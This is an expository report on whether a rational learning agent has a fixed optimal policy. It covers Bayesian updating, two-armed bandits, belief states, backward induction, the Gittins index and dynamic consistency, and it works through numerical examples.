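# Does a Perfectly Rational Learning Agent Have a Fixed Optimal Policy?

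## Histories, policies and three meanings of a fixed policy

In decision theory, an agent is anyone or anything that deliberates and acts, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that serves the agent's preferences at least as well as any other rule. Reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn by trial and error from numerical rewards, uses the same two ideas. They are fairly simple to apply to an agent that already knows how its surroundings respond to its actions. A learning agent has to find this out as it goes, and it acts differently as a result, so it is not obvious that one rule could be best for it from the first action to the last. Whether such a rule exists depends on what counts as a rule and what it means for a rule to stay fixed.

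### The agent and its environment

The agent acts, observes what happens, and acts again. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, use the example of someone who eats either pizza or pasta every evening, prefers pizza, and dislikes having the same food twice in a row. The choice of dish is the action. What the diner sees and tastes is the observation, and the diner's enjoyment, put as a number, is the reward. It is convenient to count the reward as part of the observation. The history is then the full sequence of actions and observations so far:

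h = a₁ o₁ a₂ o₂ … aₜ oₜ

The diner's history might be "pizza, very good; pizza again, rather dull; pasta, good". *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose history consists of every motor command and data packet it has sent and everything its cameras and sensors have picked up.

The environment is whatever returns observations and rewards in response to actions. Mathematically, it is a set of probabilities P(o | h, a), where P(o | h, a) is the probability of observation o when the agent takes action a after history h. The formula must include the history because the past can affect what happens next. For example, the same pizza gives the diner less pleasure if last night's dinner was pizza too.

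Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own preferences. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the illustration is a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Give Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. If the traveller is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. That figure is the lottery's expected value (or expected utility), which is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

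expected value = Σ probability × utility = 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4

When an agent acts many times, the outcome is a history, and the history's utility is normally a sum of its rewards, each weighted by when it arrives. The weights usually favour early rewards, and they keep the total finite when the interaction has no end.

Usually the agent does not know which environment it faces. Its prior is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible environments before it observes anything. A commenter on *The Bayesian Agent* (2012), a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a bowl of jellybeans to show how much the prior matters. Someone draws three beans, all red. If the person knows the bowl started with ten red and ten white beans, the chance that the next one is red is 7/17. If they know that a separate coin toss decided each bean's colour, the chance is still 1/2. If they began by thinking every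 proportion of red beans equally likely, it is 4/5.

The posterior is what the prior becomes once the agent has updated it on the history by Bayes' rule. For a possible environment E,

P(E | h) = P(E) × P(observations | E, actions) ÷ (the same product summed over all possible environments)

In this standard formula only the observations count as evidence. The agent chose the actions itself, so the formula takes them as given.

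Shi (2025), in *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, describes a classic puzzle that is small enough to work through. A tiger sits behind one of two doors. Opening the tiger's door costs 100, opening the other door brings 10, and listening costs 1 and gives the tiger's true position 85% of the time. Suppose the agent starts at even odds and then hears the tiger on the left. The posterior probability that it is on the left is

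0.5 × 0.85 ÷ (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.15) = 0.85

and the expected value of opening the right-hand door at that point is 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5.

### Policies and state policies

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. If the agent randomises, the policy instead gives the probability of each action a after history h, written π(a | h). "Try each dish twice, and from then on order the one with the better average so far" is a policy. A policy is like a complete set of if-then instructions, including instructions for histories that will never occur. Game theorists call the same object a strategy. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) matches this pair of terms and many others.

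A policy and an environment together determine the probability of every history, which is the product of the probabilities of its actions and observations, each given what came before it. The expected value of the policy is the average utility of the histories it can lead to, weighted by these probabilities. Leike assumes that there are finitely many actions and observations, that rewards have an upper and a lower limit, and that the weights on rewards have a finite sum. Under these assumptions, every environment has an optimal policy that needs no randomness. An environment may have several optimal policies, since two actions can be equally good.

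The problem with policies in this sense is their size. With two actions and two observations, there are already 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible histories of ten steps. A state policy is far smaller because it gives an action based on the current state or observation alone. University of Edinburgh lecture slides use the example of a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its state policy is to search for cans when its battery is high and recharge when the battery is low, regardless of what it did an hour ago.

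Textbooks on known environments mostly use state policies because, in a Markov decision process, some state policy does at least as well as every policy that uses the full history. Shi defines a Markov decision process as one in which the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, and do not change over time. Jamieson, lecturing at the University of Washington, presents the theorem as surprising, given how much larger the class of history-based policies is.

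The central step of the proof in the lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem* shows that, for any policy and starting state, some state policy has the same expected value. A policy's expected value depends only on how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less, just as later rewards do. The matching state policy picks each action in a state in the same proportion as the original policy did there overall. Since the next state depends only on the current state and action, the state policy produces the same weighted totals, and therefore the same value, without using memory. A further argument shows that a single state policy is best from every starting state.

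All this depends on a description of the state that contains everything relevant. Shi looked for such a description in a medical case, choosing insulin doses from hourly records of blood glucose, food and exercise for six people with type 1 diabetes. Statistical tests rejected the hypothesis that the last one, two or three hours of data were enough, but did not reject it for four. Dosing rules based on the last hour alone had an estimated return of −90.82, where 0 would be perfect, against −52.57 for rules based on four hours. Six patients are too few to rank the longer histories reliably (the estimates for two to ten hours vary between about −53 and −65), but the gap between one hour and several is large.

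A more basic obstacle is that a learner, unlike an agent that already knows its environment, needs its history as evidence. In the tiger puzzle, an agent that uses only the latest sound must act the same way whether it has heard the tiger on the left once or five times in a row. If the agent could observe the tiger's position, a state policy would be enough again. More generally, as Leike puts it, "learning agents are not Markov." However, the agent need not store every detail of its history. According to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a belief state, which the agent updates by Bayes' rule, holds all the information that an optimal policy needs.

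### Learning as a single function

It may still sound odd that an agent which keeps revising its behaviour could be following one policy all along. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, divide the agent into parts in a way that makes this easier to see. One part condenses the history h into a state, S(h). The agent also has a stock of state policies and a learning rule, σ, which selects one of them in light of the history. The selected state policy then gives the action:

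action after h = σ(h) applied to S(h)

As the history h grows, the state policy σ(h) can change from day to day, and this change is the learning. The rule σ stays the same. The right-hand side depends only on h, so it is a function from histories to actions, which is a policy. For example, the diner who orders whichever dish has the better average may be following "always order pasta" on Tuesday and "always order pizza" on Friday, but the rule about averages is the same on both days.

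Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) therefore hold, in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, that "there is no real distinction between an agent and a policy". (They also prove that one can view every agent as searching over simpler policies, which matters later for agents with limited means.) The point also applies to working systems. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) includes among its examples DQN and MuZero, two game-playing programs from DeepMind that adjust their parameters as they learn. One can treat those parameters as part of the program's internal state and the adjustment as part of a fixed rule for updating that state.

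Even a foolish learner is a function from histories to actions, so having a policy is no evidence that the policy is good. This formulation also covers only changes that follow from the agent's own history. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, point out that engineers often retrain a deployed system from outside, when they judge that retraining is due. Such a change is not part of the system's policy unless we count the engineers as part of the agent.

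Bowling and Elelimy use "policy" to mean what this report calls a state policy, a fixed rule from states to actions. That is the sense they intend when they write that the environments of interest to them should not allow a fixed optimal policy. Leike's optimal policies are functions of the whole history, so a reader comparing the two could easily think they disagree about more than they do.

### Three senses of "fixed"

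Once policies are functions of histories, the question of whether a learner has a fixed optimal policy comes apart into three.

An agent has constancy of action if it takes the same action whenever the outside situation is the same. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) describes an algorithm that recommends news articles and learns from readers' responses. The algorithm may show the same user different articles as its data accumulate. Constancy of action is a demanding standard, because it excludes even a rule that takes account of the date and nothing else about the past.

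Dynamic consistency, which Lattimore and Hutter call time consistency, means that the plan that was best at the start remains best after each observation. For a learner, the plan that is best at the start is the Bayes-optimal policy, the one with the highest expected utility when the possible environments are weighted by the prior. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) likewise treats this policy as a function from histories to actions. Suppose a diner decides on Monday to have pasta on Tuesday and, if it is bad, pizza on Wednesday. If the pasta is bad, ordering pizza on Wednesday changes the dish but follows the plan. The plan is dynamically inconsistent only if the diner, having eaten the bad pasta, now thinks something other than pizza would be best.

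Convergence means that an agent's behaviour settles down in the long run. Abel and colleagues write in their paper on bounded agents that, on the usual account, an agent has converged when its behaviour or performance in each state of the environment stops changing. They find the idea much less clear when the agent is described by its own internal state, and offer two complementary definitions, one for behaviour and one for performance. Researchers differ on whether convergence is desirable. Behdin and colleagues accept it for a checkers program that has provably solved the game, but reject it for most deployed systems that still receive a usable reward signal. They hold up Cursor Tab as a good example, a code-completion tool whose developers collect fresh data and update it every one and a half to two hours.

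Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. Someone who resolves every evening to start eating salad tomorrow, but always orders pizza, takes the same action in the same situation and has settled habits. Yet they abandon their plan every day. Someone who plans to eat at a new restaurant each night, and does so, follows their plan exactly. But they never make the same choice twice, even though they are in the same situation each time, hungry in the same city in the evening, and their behaviour never settles on one place.

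## How observations change the best action

The simplest problem in which a learner's best action depends on its history is a choice between two slot machines. Mathematicians call it the two-armed bandit problem, after the slot machine's nickname, and call each machine an arm. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) traces it to the biostatistician Thompson, who had medical trials in mind in 1933. A doctor with two treatments wants to learn which one works better, but also wants to cure the patients who arrive in the meantime.

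### A safe arm and a risky arm

Suppose that each pull of an arm pays either 1 or nothing. The safe arm pays with probability 0.55, and the agent knows this. The risky arm pays with a probability θ that the agent does not know. The agent's prior is uniform, meaning that it starts out thinking every value of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. It wants as many payouts as it can get from a fixed number of pulls. (The mathematician Richard Bellman studied a version of this in 1956, also with one known arm and one unknown arm, but with no limit on the number of pulls.)

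With a uniform prior, Bayes' rule leads to a simple formula. After s successes and f failures on the risky arm, the probability that its next pull succeeds is

(s + 1) ÷ (s + f + 2)

The agent makes its estimate as if it had seen one success and one failure before it began. The same formula gave 4/5 for the jellybeans, after three red beans and no white ones. For the risky arm, the agent's estimate is 1/2 at the start, 2/3 after one success and 1/3 after one failure.

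If the agent has only one pull, the safe arm is better, with an expected payout of 0.55 against 0.5.

If it has two pulls, the best plan is to try the risky arm first, stay with it after a success, and move to the safe arm after a failure. The expected number of payouts is

0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 1.108

whereas two pulls of the safe arm bring 1.10. The difference is small but easy to account for. Choosing the risky arm for the first pull costs 0.05 on average. If that pull succeeds, which happens half the time, the agent expects 2/3 from its second pull instead of 0.55. That is a gain of 0.117, or 0.058 on average over both outcomes, which slightly exceeds the cost. A failure does no further harm, because the agent can go back to the safe arm. Information that costs nothing can never lower an agent's expected utility, as the next section explains, but here the agent has to pay for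 it, and it is only just worth the price. The order matters too. The safe arm followed by the risky arm brings only 1.05, since whatever the agent learns from its last pull comes too late to use.

An agent that already knew θ would do better still. There is a 55% chance that θ is below 0.55, in which case this agent would take the safe arm. Otherwise θ lies between 0.55 and 1, with an average of 0.775, and it would take the risky arm. Before it finds out θ, it can therefore expect

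0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.775 = 0.65125

from each pull, or 1.3025 from two. The learner's 1.108 is the best that anyone can do without that knowledge.

With three pulls, the case for trying the risky arm is much stronger. The agent again starts with it, and takes the safe arm for both remaining pulls if the first one fails. If the first one succeeds, the agent pulls the risky arm again. It then stays for the third pull if it has seen two successes (the estimate is now 3/4), and otherwise moves to the safe arm. After a first success, the last two pulls are worth

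2/3 + 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 0.55 = 1.35

so the whole plan is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.35 + 0.5 × 1.10 = 1.725, against 1.65 for three pulls of the safe arm.

### The same estimate, a different best action

If the risky arm in the three-pull problem succeeds once and then fails once, the agent estimates its average payout at (1 + 1) ÷ (2 + 2) = 1/2, the same as at the start. The best action was the risky arm at the start and is now the safe arm, even though neither the machines nor the estimate has changed. The best action changes because only one pull remains, so the agent has no later pull in which to use what it learns, and only the next payout matters.

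Running out of time is only part of the explanation. Suppose the agent has seen one success and one failure but still has two pulls left. An agent that had never tried the risky arm would try it at this point, for 1.108 against 1.10. For the agent with some experience, the risky arm is worth

0.5 + 0.5 × 3/5 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 1.075

and the safe arm is better. The reason is that the experienced agent learns less from another pull. A success would raise its estimate only to 3/5, where it would raise the novice's to 2/3. With three pulls left, even the experienced agent should go on with the risky arm, for 1.66 against 1.65. The best action therefore depends on how sure the agent is of its estimate as well as on how long it has left.

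Researchers call this the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. An agent exploits when it takes the action with the highest expected reward by its current estimates, and explores when it takes another action for what it may reveal. Duff and Barto explain in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems* that if a very good option looks bad at first, an agent that only exploits may never collect the evidence it needs to correct its estimate.

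In the example, this agent would never pull the risky arm, because 0.5 is less than 0.55 and the 0.5 never changes. It would expect 550 payouts from 1,000 pulls. An agent with even a crude plan, such as pulling the risky arm 20 times and then settling on whichever arm looks better, can expect about 643. An agent that knew θ from the start would expect 651.

Exploring too much is also a mistake. Jacko compared several rules by exact calculation for trials of up to 2,400 patients, with two treatments whose true success rates differed by 0.2. Splitting the patients equally between the treatments gave the fewest successes on average. Rules that always chose the treatment with the better record so far tended to stick to one too readily, and relatively often it was the worse one. The Bayes-optimal policy did best in three of the four settings. In the fourth, where the true rates were 0.1 and 0.3,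 a simpler rule beat it. This can happen because a Bayes-optimal policy is best on average over the prior, but not necessarily for each value of θ.

The Bayes-optimal policy strikes this balance without putting any separate value on information. The calculations above counted only payouts, and exploration was better whenever it led to more of them. However, the policy does not guarantee that the agent finds the better arm. In the three-pull problem, the agent permanently abandons the risky arm after a first failure, although there is still a 20% chance that it is the better one.

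### Belief states

By the last of three pulls, an agent may have had any of 16 histories, since each earlier pull has two possible arms and two possible outcomes. Counting the earlier pulls as well, there are 21 histories after which it has to choose. The agent only needs to know how many successes and failures it has had on the risky arm and how many pulls remain, which reduces the 21 histories to ten cases. It learns nothing from a payout on the safe arm, and a success followed by a failure is the same evidence about θ as a failure followed by a success.

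In general, this summary is the belief state, which combines the posterior with the current observable state. Duff and Barto call it a "hyperstate" and credit the idea to Bellman and Kalaba (1959). In a bandit problem nothing outside the agent changes, so the belief state is just the posterior, and with a uniform prior the two counts determine it.

The belief state includes the whole posterior, and an estimate of θ can't replace it. In the tiger puzzle, hearing the tiger on the left and then on the right returns the posterior to even odds, so the agent is back in the belief state it started in. A success and a failure on the risky arm also return the estimate to where it was, but they leave the agent in a different belief state, because very high and very low values of θ are now less plausible than before.

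In most problems the observable state matters as well. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) uses the example of an online shop that suggests products to its customers. The observable state includes the contents of the customer's basket, the action is a suggestion, and the customer then buys the product, keeps browsing or checks out. The shop does not know how likely each response is, but it can count the responses in each situation, as the agent did for the risky arm. Suppose it starts with a count of 1 for each of the three responses to "suggest a kettle to someone with an empty basket". It then suggests a kettle to five such customers, and two buy it, two keep browsing and one leaves. The counts are now 3, 3 and 2, so the probability that the next such customer buys the kettle is 3/8. The shop's belief state consists of the current customer's basket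 and all such counts.

### A decision process with known probabilities

Belief states let us treat learning as a kind of planning. The agent does not know θ, which determines how the risky arm behaves, but it can calculate the probability of each possible next belief state. Before its first pull, for example, it expects to move to the belief state "one success" with probability 1/2 and to "one failure" otherwise. These probabilities depend only on the current belief state and the action, so the belief states form a Markov decision process in which the agent knows all the probabilities.

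Bellman noticed this too, according to van Hee (1978), a monograph on controlling processes whose probabilities are not fully known. Hinderer gave the first systematic proof in 1970, for problems with countably many states and actions, and Rieder soon extended it to more general ones. Martin's *Bayesian Decision Problems and Markov Chains* (1967), an early book on the subject, began as a doctoral thesis at MIT. The form with counts, as in the shop, is called the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, or Bayes-adaptive MDP. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues credit it to Duff's *Optimal learning* (2002).

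The value of a belief state is the expected total reward from that point on if the agent acts as well as possible. Write Vₙ(b) for the value of belief state b with n steps left. Then

Vₙ(b) = max over actions a of [ r(b, a) + γ × Σ P(o | b, a) × Vₙ₋₁(b′) ]

This is the Bellman equation. The first term, r(b, a), is the immediate reward the agent expects from the action. The sum runs over the possible observations o, and b′ is the agent's belief state after updating b on the action and the observation. The probability P(o | b, a) comes from the posterior. In the shop example, it is a count divided by the total of the counts. The number γ is the weight the agent gives to the next step's rewards relative to this step's, and it is 1 in the slot machine example. When no steps remain, the value is 0.

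The equation defines each value in terms of the values one step later, so the agent can solve it by starting at the end and working backwards. This procedure is called backward induction. For the three-pull problem, it goes as follows:

1. With one pull left, the value of each belief state is either the estimate for the risky arm or 0.55, whichever is larger.
2. With two pulls left, the agent works out the value of each arm from the results of step 1. After one success, the risky arm is worth 2/3 + 2/3 × 0.75 + 1/3 × 0.55 = 1.35. The safe arm is worth 0.55 + 2/3 = 1.217, because after it the agent would go back to the risky arm.
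3. With three pulls left, it does the same with the results of step 2.

The table lists the six belief states that an agent can reach if it follows the best plan. Each arm's column shows the expected number of payouts if the agent pulls that arm next and acts optimally afterwards.

| Pulls left | Risky arm so far | Estimate | Risky arm next | Safe arm next | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
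| 3 | untried | 1/2 | 1.725 | 1.658 | risky |
| 2 | one success | 2/3 | 1.350 | 1.217 | risky |
| 2 | one failure | 1/3 | 0.883 | 1.100 | safe |
| 1 | two successes | 3/4 | 0.750 | 0.550 | risky |
| 1 | one success, one failure | 1/2 | 0.500 | 0.550 | safe |
| 1 | one failure | 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.550 | safe |

Backward induction produces a complete policy because it also finds the best action in the other four belief states, such as "untried, two pulls left", which the agent would reach only if it departed from the plan.

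The table is a fixed rule that the agent could write down before its first pull and never revise. Each observation only moves the agent to another row, so it may pull the risky arm twice and then the safe arm, even though the two machines are the same each time.

When the number of steps is finite, the rule must depend on the time left as well as the belief state. If the interaction never ends and γ is a constant below 1, the same belief state poses the same decision problem at any time, so the rule can depend on the belief state alone. The optimal policy is then a state policy, provided that we count the agent's beliefs as part of the state.

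### The Gittins index

With several unknown arms, the belief state includes a posterior for each arm. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of arms, so backward induction soon becomes impractical. Gittins, at first with Jones, found a solution in the 1970s. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) retells a later exchange in which one eminent researcher asks another what he would say if he heard that the problem had been solved, and is told that it is not the kind of problem that can be solved.

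Their solution rates each arm separately. An arm's rating, now called its Gittins index, is the payout probability a safe arm would need for the agent to be indifferent between the two arms. The optimal policy is to pull the arm with the highest index, update that arm's posterior and index, and repeat.

The risky arm illustrates this, although the number of pulls is limited here and the standard index assumes the agent continues forever. Suppose two pulls are left and the arm is untried. The agent would pull it once, and again only after a success. It can expect 0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.833 payouts from an average of 1.5 pulls, or 0.556 per pull. A safe arm would have to pay with probability 0.556 to be equally attractive, so one that pays with probability 0.55 is slightly worse. The risky arm's expected payouts per pull are 1.083 ÷ 1.833 = 0.591 with three pulls left and 0.5 with only one. After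 one success and one failure, with two pulls left, they are 0.533, which is below 0.55, so the experienced agent preferred the safe arm.

Ghavamzadeh and colleagues give the general formula for an agent that discounts later rewards by a constant factor:

index = max over stopping rules of (expected discounted reward until stopping ÷ expected discounted number of pulls until stopping)

A stopping rule determines when to give up on the arm, given its results so far. One such rule is to stop after a single pull, so the index is never lower than the current estimate. The difference between the index and the estimate is the value of being able to learn about the arm and then choose whether to continue.

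An agent that looks only one step ahead can miss the best action, as an example from Scully and Terenin shows. The agent has an open box with a prize of 10, and can pay 1 to open either of two closed boxes. Box A contains 14 with probability 1/2, Box B contains 18 with probability 1/5, and each is otherwise empty. The agent may open both but can keep only one prize. If it could open only one more box, A would be the better choice, with an expected net value of 11 against 10.6 for B. But since it can open the second box if the first is empty, it should start with B, which gives an expected net value of 11.4, against 11.3 for starting with A.

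The indices give the right order immediately. If the agent already had a prize of 12, opening A would give it a 50% chance of gaining 2, which on average exactly covers the cost of 1. So the index of A is 12, and a similar calculation for B gives 13.

The theorem depends on fairly strict conditions, including that pulling one arm reveals nothing about the others and that an arm stays exactly as it is while the agent pulls another. As Jacko points out, a fixed number of pulls already breaks the second condition, because each pull reduces the time left for every arm. The comparison of one unknown arm with a safe arm is still exact in that case. The conditions fail more seriously in the shop, where a suggestion changes what is in the basket and so affects how the customer will respond to every other product. Scully and Terenin call the theorem "rather fragile", although they also describe problems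 in which the index works very well without being optimal.

### Exact solutions and approximations

Problems like the shop's usually have no such shortcut, so the agent must use backward induction over all the belief states it might reach. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues note that if any state can follow any other, the number of states to consider is multiplied by the number of observable states at every step. With ten observable states and a horizon of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ to consider. Bellman called this the problem of the expanding grid. According to van Hee, the examples in Martin's book had only two states and two actions but still took a lot of computing time. Six years later, other researchers called a problem with four states and two actions moderate in size.

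These figures count every sequence of events separately, but the problem is easier when many sequences lead to the same posterior. With one safe arm, one risky arm and 100 pulls, there are more than 10⁵⁹ histories but only 171,700 combinations of counts and time left. The number of combinations grows roughly with the cube of the number of pulls, much more slowly than exponential growth.

Jacko used this to solve the problem with two unknown arms. Most published solutions had stopped at between 100 and 240 pulls, and several experts had called longer problems intractable. Jacko's program solved the problem for 1,000 pulls within minutes on an ordinary computer, and for about 4,000 within days. The solutions also show that an agent with many pulls loses little by having to learn which arm is better. With 3,000 pulls and uniform priors, an agent that already knew would expect 2,000 payouts,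 and the Bayes-optimal learner expects only about 5 fewer.

These savings shrink quickly as problems get larger. A problem with two states and two actions needs eight counts, while one with ten states and five actions needs 500. If the environment can depend arbitrarily on the whole history, every history may have a different belief state, and exponential growth is then unavoidable.

For larger problems, researchers therefore rely on approximations. Duff and Barto describe one in which the agent plans only a few steps ahead, uses rough values for everything beyond that, takes the first action of the plan, and then plans again. They themselves propose treating the choice in each state as a small bandit problem and using its Gittins indices, but they had not yet tested this when they wrote the paper. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) surveys another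 approach, which is to train a neural network on many related tasks until it can adapt quickly to a new one.

Thompson sampling, one of the most popular approximations, dates back to a 1933 paper by Thompson. The agent draws one possible environment at random from its posterior and takes the action that would be best in it. For an untried risky arm, the agent draws a value of θ and pulls the arm if the value is above 0.55, which happens 45% of the time. The method does not look ahead, so the agent would do the same even on its last pull, when exploring is pointless. Its expected payout from that pull would be 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.5275 instead of 0.55. However, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues report a proof that in two-armed problems Thompson sampling chooses the worse arm, on average over the prior, at most twice as often as an optimal policy does.

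Upper confidence bound rules add a bonus to each arm's average payout and pick the arm with the highest total. The bonus is larger for arms the agent has seldom tried. In Jacko's calculations, the standard versions lost five to ten times as many payouts to learning as the Bayes-optimal policy did. A version with a much smaller bonus, which Jacko chose by experiment, lost about twice as many as the Bayes-optimal policy.

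## Why the best plan stays best after each observation

An agent can compare whole policies before its first action and adopt the one with the highest expected utility under its prior. It can instead work out, after each history, which continuation is best under its posterior. Both methods lead to the same behaviour in the slot machine problems, and this holds for every agent that satisfies four premises. If a policy is best for such an agent at the start, its continuation is still best after any history the agent might reach by following it. The agent therefore has a fixed optimal policy in the sense of dynamic consistency, however often its actions change.

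### The proof

Let π be a Bayes-optimal policy for an interaction with a finite number of steps, and pick some point along the way, such as the end of the first step. Every complete history passes through exactly one of the shorter histories h that are possible at that point. We can therefore sort the complete histories by how they begin, and write the expected utility of π as

V(π) = Σ P(h | π) × V(π | h)

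Here P(h | π) is the probability, judged at the start, that an agent following π reaches h. V(π | h) is the expected utility of continuing with π from h, judged by an agent that has updated on h.

This equation holds only if the agent uses the same utility over complete histories throughout. Otherwise the V(π | h) it calculates later would measure something different from the V(π) it calculated at the start. This condition can fail if the agent's weights on rewards shift over time, or if the agent is still learning its goal and can influence that goal.

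The agent must also maximise expected utility with a single prior that it updates by Bayes' rule. For each possible environment E, Bayes' rule ensures that

P(h | π) × P(E | h) = P(E) × P(h | E, π)

If we add this up over all the histories h, the right-hand side comes to P(E). In other words, the agent's possible posteriors average out to its prior, and so the expected utilities it will calculate later average out to the one it calculates now. (An agent with several priors has no single total to split up in this way.)

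Now suppose that after some history h*, which the agent has a positive probability of reaching, another continuation c is better than the rest of π. Let π′ be the policy that switches to c after h* and otherwise agrees with π. Every term of the sum stays the same except the one for h*, so

V(π′) − V(π) = P(h* | π) × [V(c | h*) − V(π | h*)]

Both factors on the right are positive. So π′ was already better than π at the start, which contradicts the assumption that π was optimal.

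Splicing in c requires two more premises. The first is perfect recall, which means the agent can tell h* apart from every other history and so can change its actions only there. If it forgot whether the risky arm had succeeded, it could not leave the arm after a failure without also leaving it after a success. The second premise is that the probabilities of observations depend on the actions the agent takes, and not on what its policy would do after other histories. If a casino could read the agent's plan and rig the first pull in response, a new instruction for failures might change the probability of a failure, which would also change the other terms of the sum.

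Cohen and Elliott (2018), in *Time consistency and moving horizons in risk measures*, call the freedom to splice policies together the "pasting property". They also show that part of the argument holds without expected utility. Suppose two policies agree up to a certain date, and on that date one is sure to look at least as good as the other. If that policy must then also look at least as good at every earlier date, optimal choices are consistent over time, whichever policies are available. Expected utility meets this condition because the weights P(h | π) are never negative. Consistency can also be trivial. As Cohen and Elliott point out, an investor who can only buy and hold never departs from the original plan, because there is no later choice to make.

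### Two examples

In the two-pull problem, the safe arm pays with probability 0.55 and the agent knows nothing about the risky arm. Consider the poor plan of pulling the risky arm twice. Split by the result of the first pull, it is worth

1/2 × (1 + 2/3) + 1/2 × (0 + 1/3) = 1

After a success, the plan needs no change. After a failure, the safe arm would yield 0.55 instead of an expected 1/3. The first pull has a 1/2 chance of failing, so switching to the safe arm after a failure raises the plan's value by 1/2 × (0.55 − 1/3) ≈ 0.108, to 1.108, which is the value of the optimal plan. An agent that found this improvement only after the failure could have found it before the first pull, when it was worth half as much because the failure might not have happened.

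*The Evolution of Bayesian Updating* proves the same result for a single signal followed by a single action. In its example, an animal has no predator nearby with probability 1/2, a snake nearby with probability 1/3 and a leopard nearby with probability 1/6. The payoffs, in number of offspring, are as follows.

| | No predator | Snake | Leopard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Climb a tree | 5 | 4 | 0 |
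| Flee | 6 | 1 | 2 |

The animal hears an alarm whenever there is a predator, but the alarm is the same for both kinds. Always staying put yields 5 offspring on average. Fleeing at the alarm and otherwise staying put yields 5.67, and fleeing is the most cautious response to the alarm because it guarantees at least one offspring. After an alarm, the posterior probability of a snake is 2/3, so climbing yields an average of 8/3 offspring and fleeing only 4/3. Climbing at the alarm and otherwise staying put yields 6.33 on average, the most of the nine possible policies.

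The animal needs no beliefs to follow this policy. A fixed reflex to climb at the sound of an alarm is the same policy, and natural selection could favour it without the animal ever updating. According to the paper, however, selection favours the highest expected number of offspring only if the risks to different animals are independent. When a harsh winter hits the whole population at once, the variability in the number of offspring matters as well as the average. A population that follows the policy with the highest average may then do worse in the long run, so the argument for Bayesian updating doesn't apply in that case.

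### Ties and histories of probability zero

An agent may have more than one optimal policy. If the safe arm gave a reward with probability 5/9, trying the risky arm first and pulling the safe arm twice would both have an expected total reward of 10/9. Dynamic consistency requires only that the original plan remain among the best. The agent can switch between equally good continuations without losing any expected reward.

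Multiple policies can also be optimal because they differ only after histories that the agent's own policy rules out. In the two-pull problem, a complete policy has an instruction for the first pull and one for each of its four possible results, which makes 32 policies. Four of them are optimal at the start. All four begin with the risky arm, stay with it after a success and switch to the safe arm after a failure. They differ only in what the agent should do after a first pull of the safe arm. Three of them contain a mistake there, because after at least one result they choose the risky arm, worth 0.5, over the safe arm, worth 0.55. The mistake does not affect the expected utility at the start, since an agent following the plan never begins with the safe arm. Backward induction avoids such mistakes because it finds the best action after these histories too.

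The right action is harder to determine after an observation to which the agent's prior gave probability zero. If a machine pays 3 when the agent was certain it could pay only 1 or nothing, applying Bayes' rule means dividing by zero, so there is no posterior. *Inertial Updating* (2023) points out that dynamic consistency does not restrict the agent's beliefs in such cases, and calls this a major drawback of the standard model. One remedy is a lexicographic prior, a ranked list of priors from which the agent uses the first that gave the observation a positive probability.

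### Why free information never hurts

Suppose the agent has only one pull, but may first watch someone else pull the risky arm, at no cost. If that pull succeeds, the agent's estimate rises to 2/3 and it pulls the risky arm. If it fails, the agent takes the safe arm. The expected payout is

1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 0.55 = 0.608

compared with 0.55 without the free look. The general result is Good's theorem, published in 1967 by the statistician I. J. Good, although *The Evolution of Bayesian Updating* also credits the philosopher Frank Ramsey. An agent that receives free information before it acts, and updates on it by Bayes' rule, can expect at least as much utility as it could without the information.

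The theorem follows from comparing policies. An informed agent can ignore the information and do what it would have done anyway, so its best policy is at least as good as that. By the central result, the agent will still want to follow the best policy once it knows what the information is. The argument needs this second step because an agent that expected to react badly to some news would have a reason to avoid it. Galanis (2019) proves in *Dynamic Consistency, Valuable Information and Subjective Beliefs* that, for a broad class of preferences, an agent always welcomes more information if and only if it satisfies one half of dynamic consistency. This half requires that whatever the agent would prefer after learning an event, it also prefers beforehand, provided that the options lead to the same outcomes if the event does not occur.

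Even free information is useful only if it might change what the agent does. If the safe arm paid with probability 0.7, a single look at the risky arm would be useless, because even a success would raise the estimate only to 2/3. Two looks would be useful, because both succeed with probability 1/3, which would raise the estimate to 3/4 and lead the agent to choose the risky arm instead. Two looks would therefore raise the agent's expected payout from 0.7 to 1/3 × 0.75 + 2/3 × 0.7 ≈ 0.717.

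The theorem also assumes that the information affects only the agent's beliefs. Galanis mentions an example by the economist Jack Hirshleifer in which public information leaves everyone worse off because it removes opportunities for mutual insurance. Two farmers who don't know whose crop will fail can agree to share the loss. If they both learn from a forecast whose crop will fail, the farmer whose crop is safe no longer has a reason to agree.

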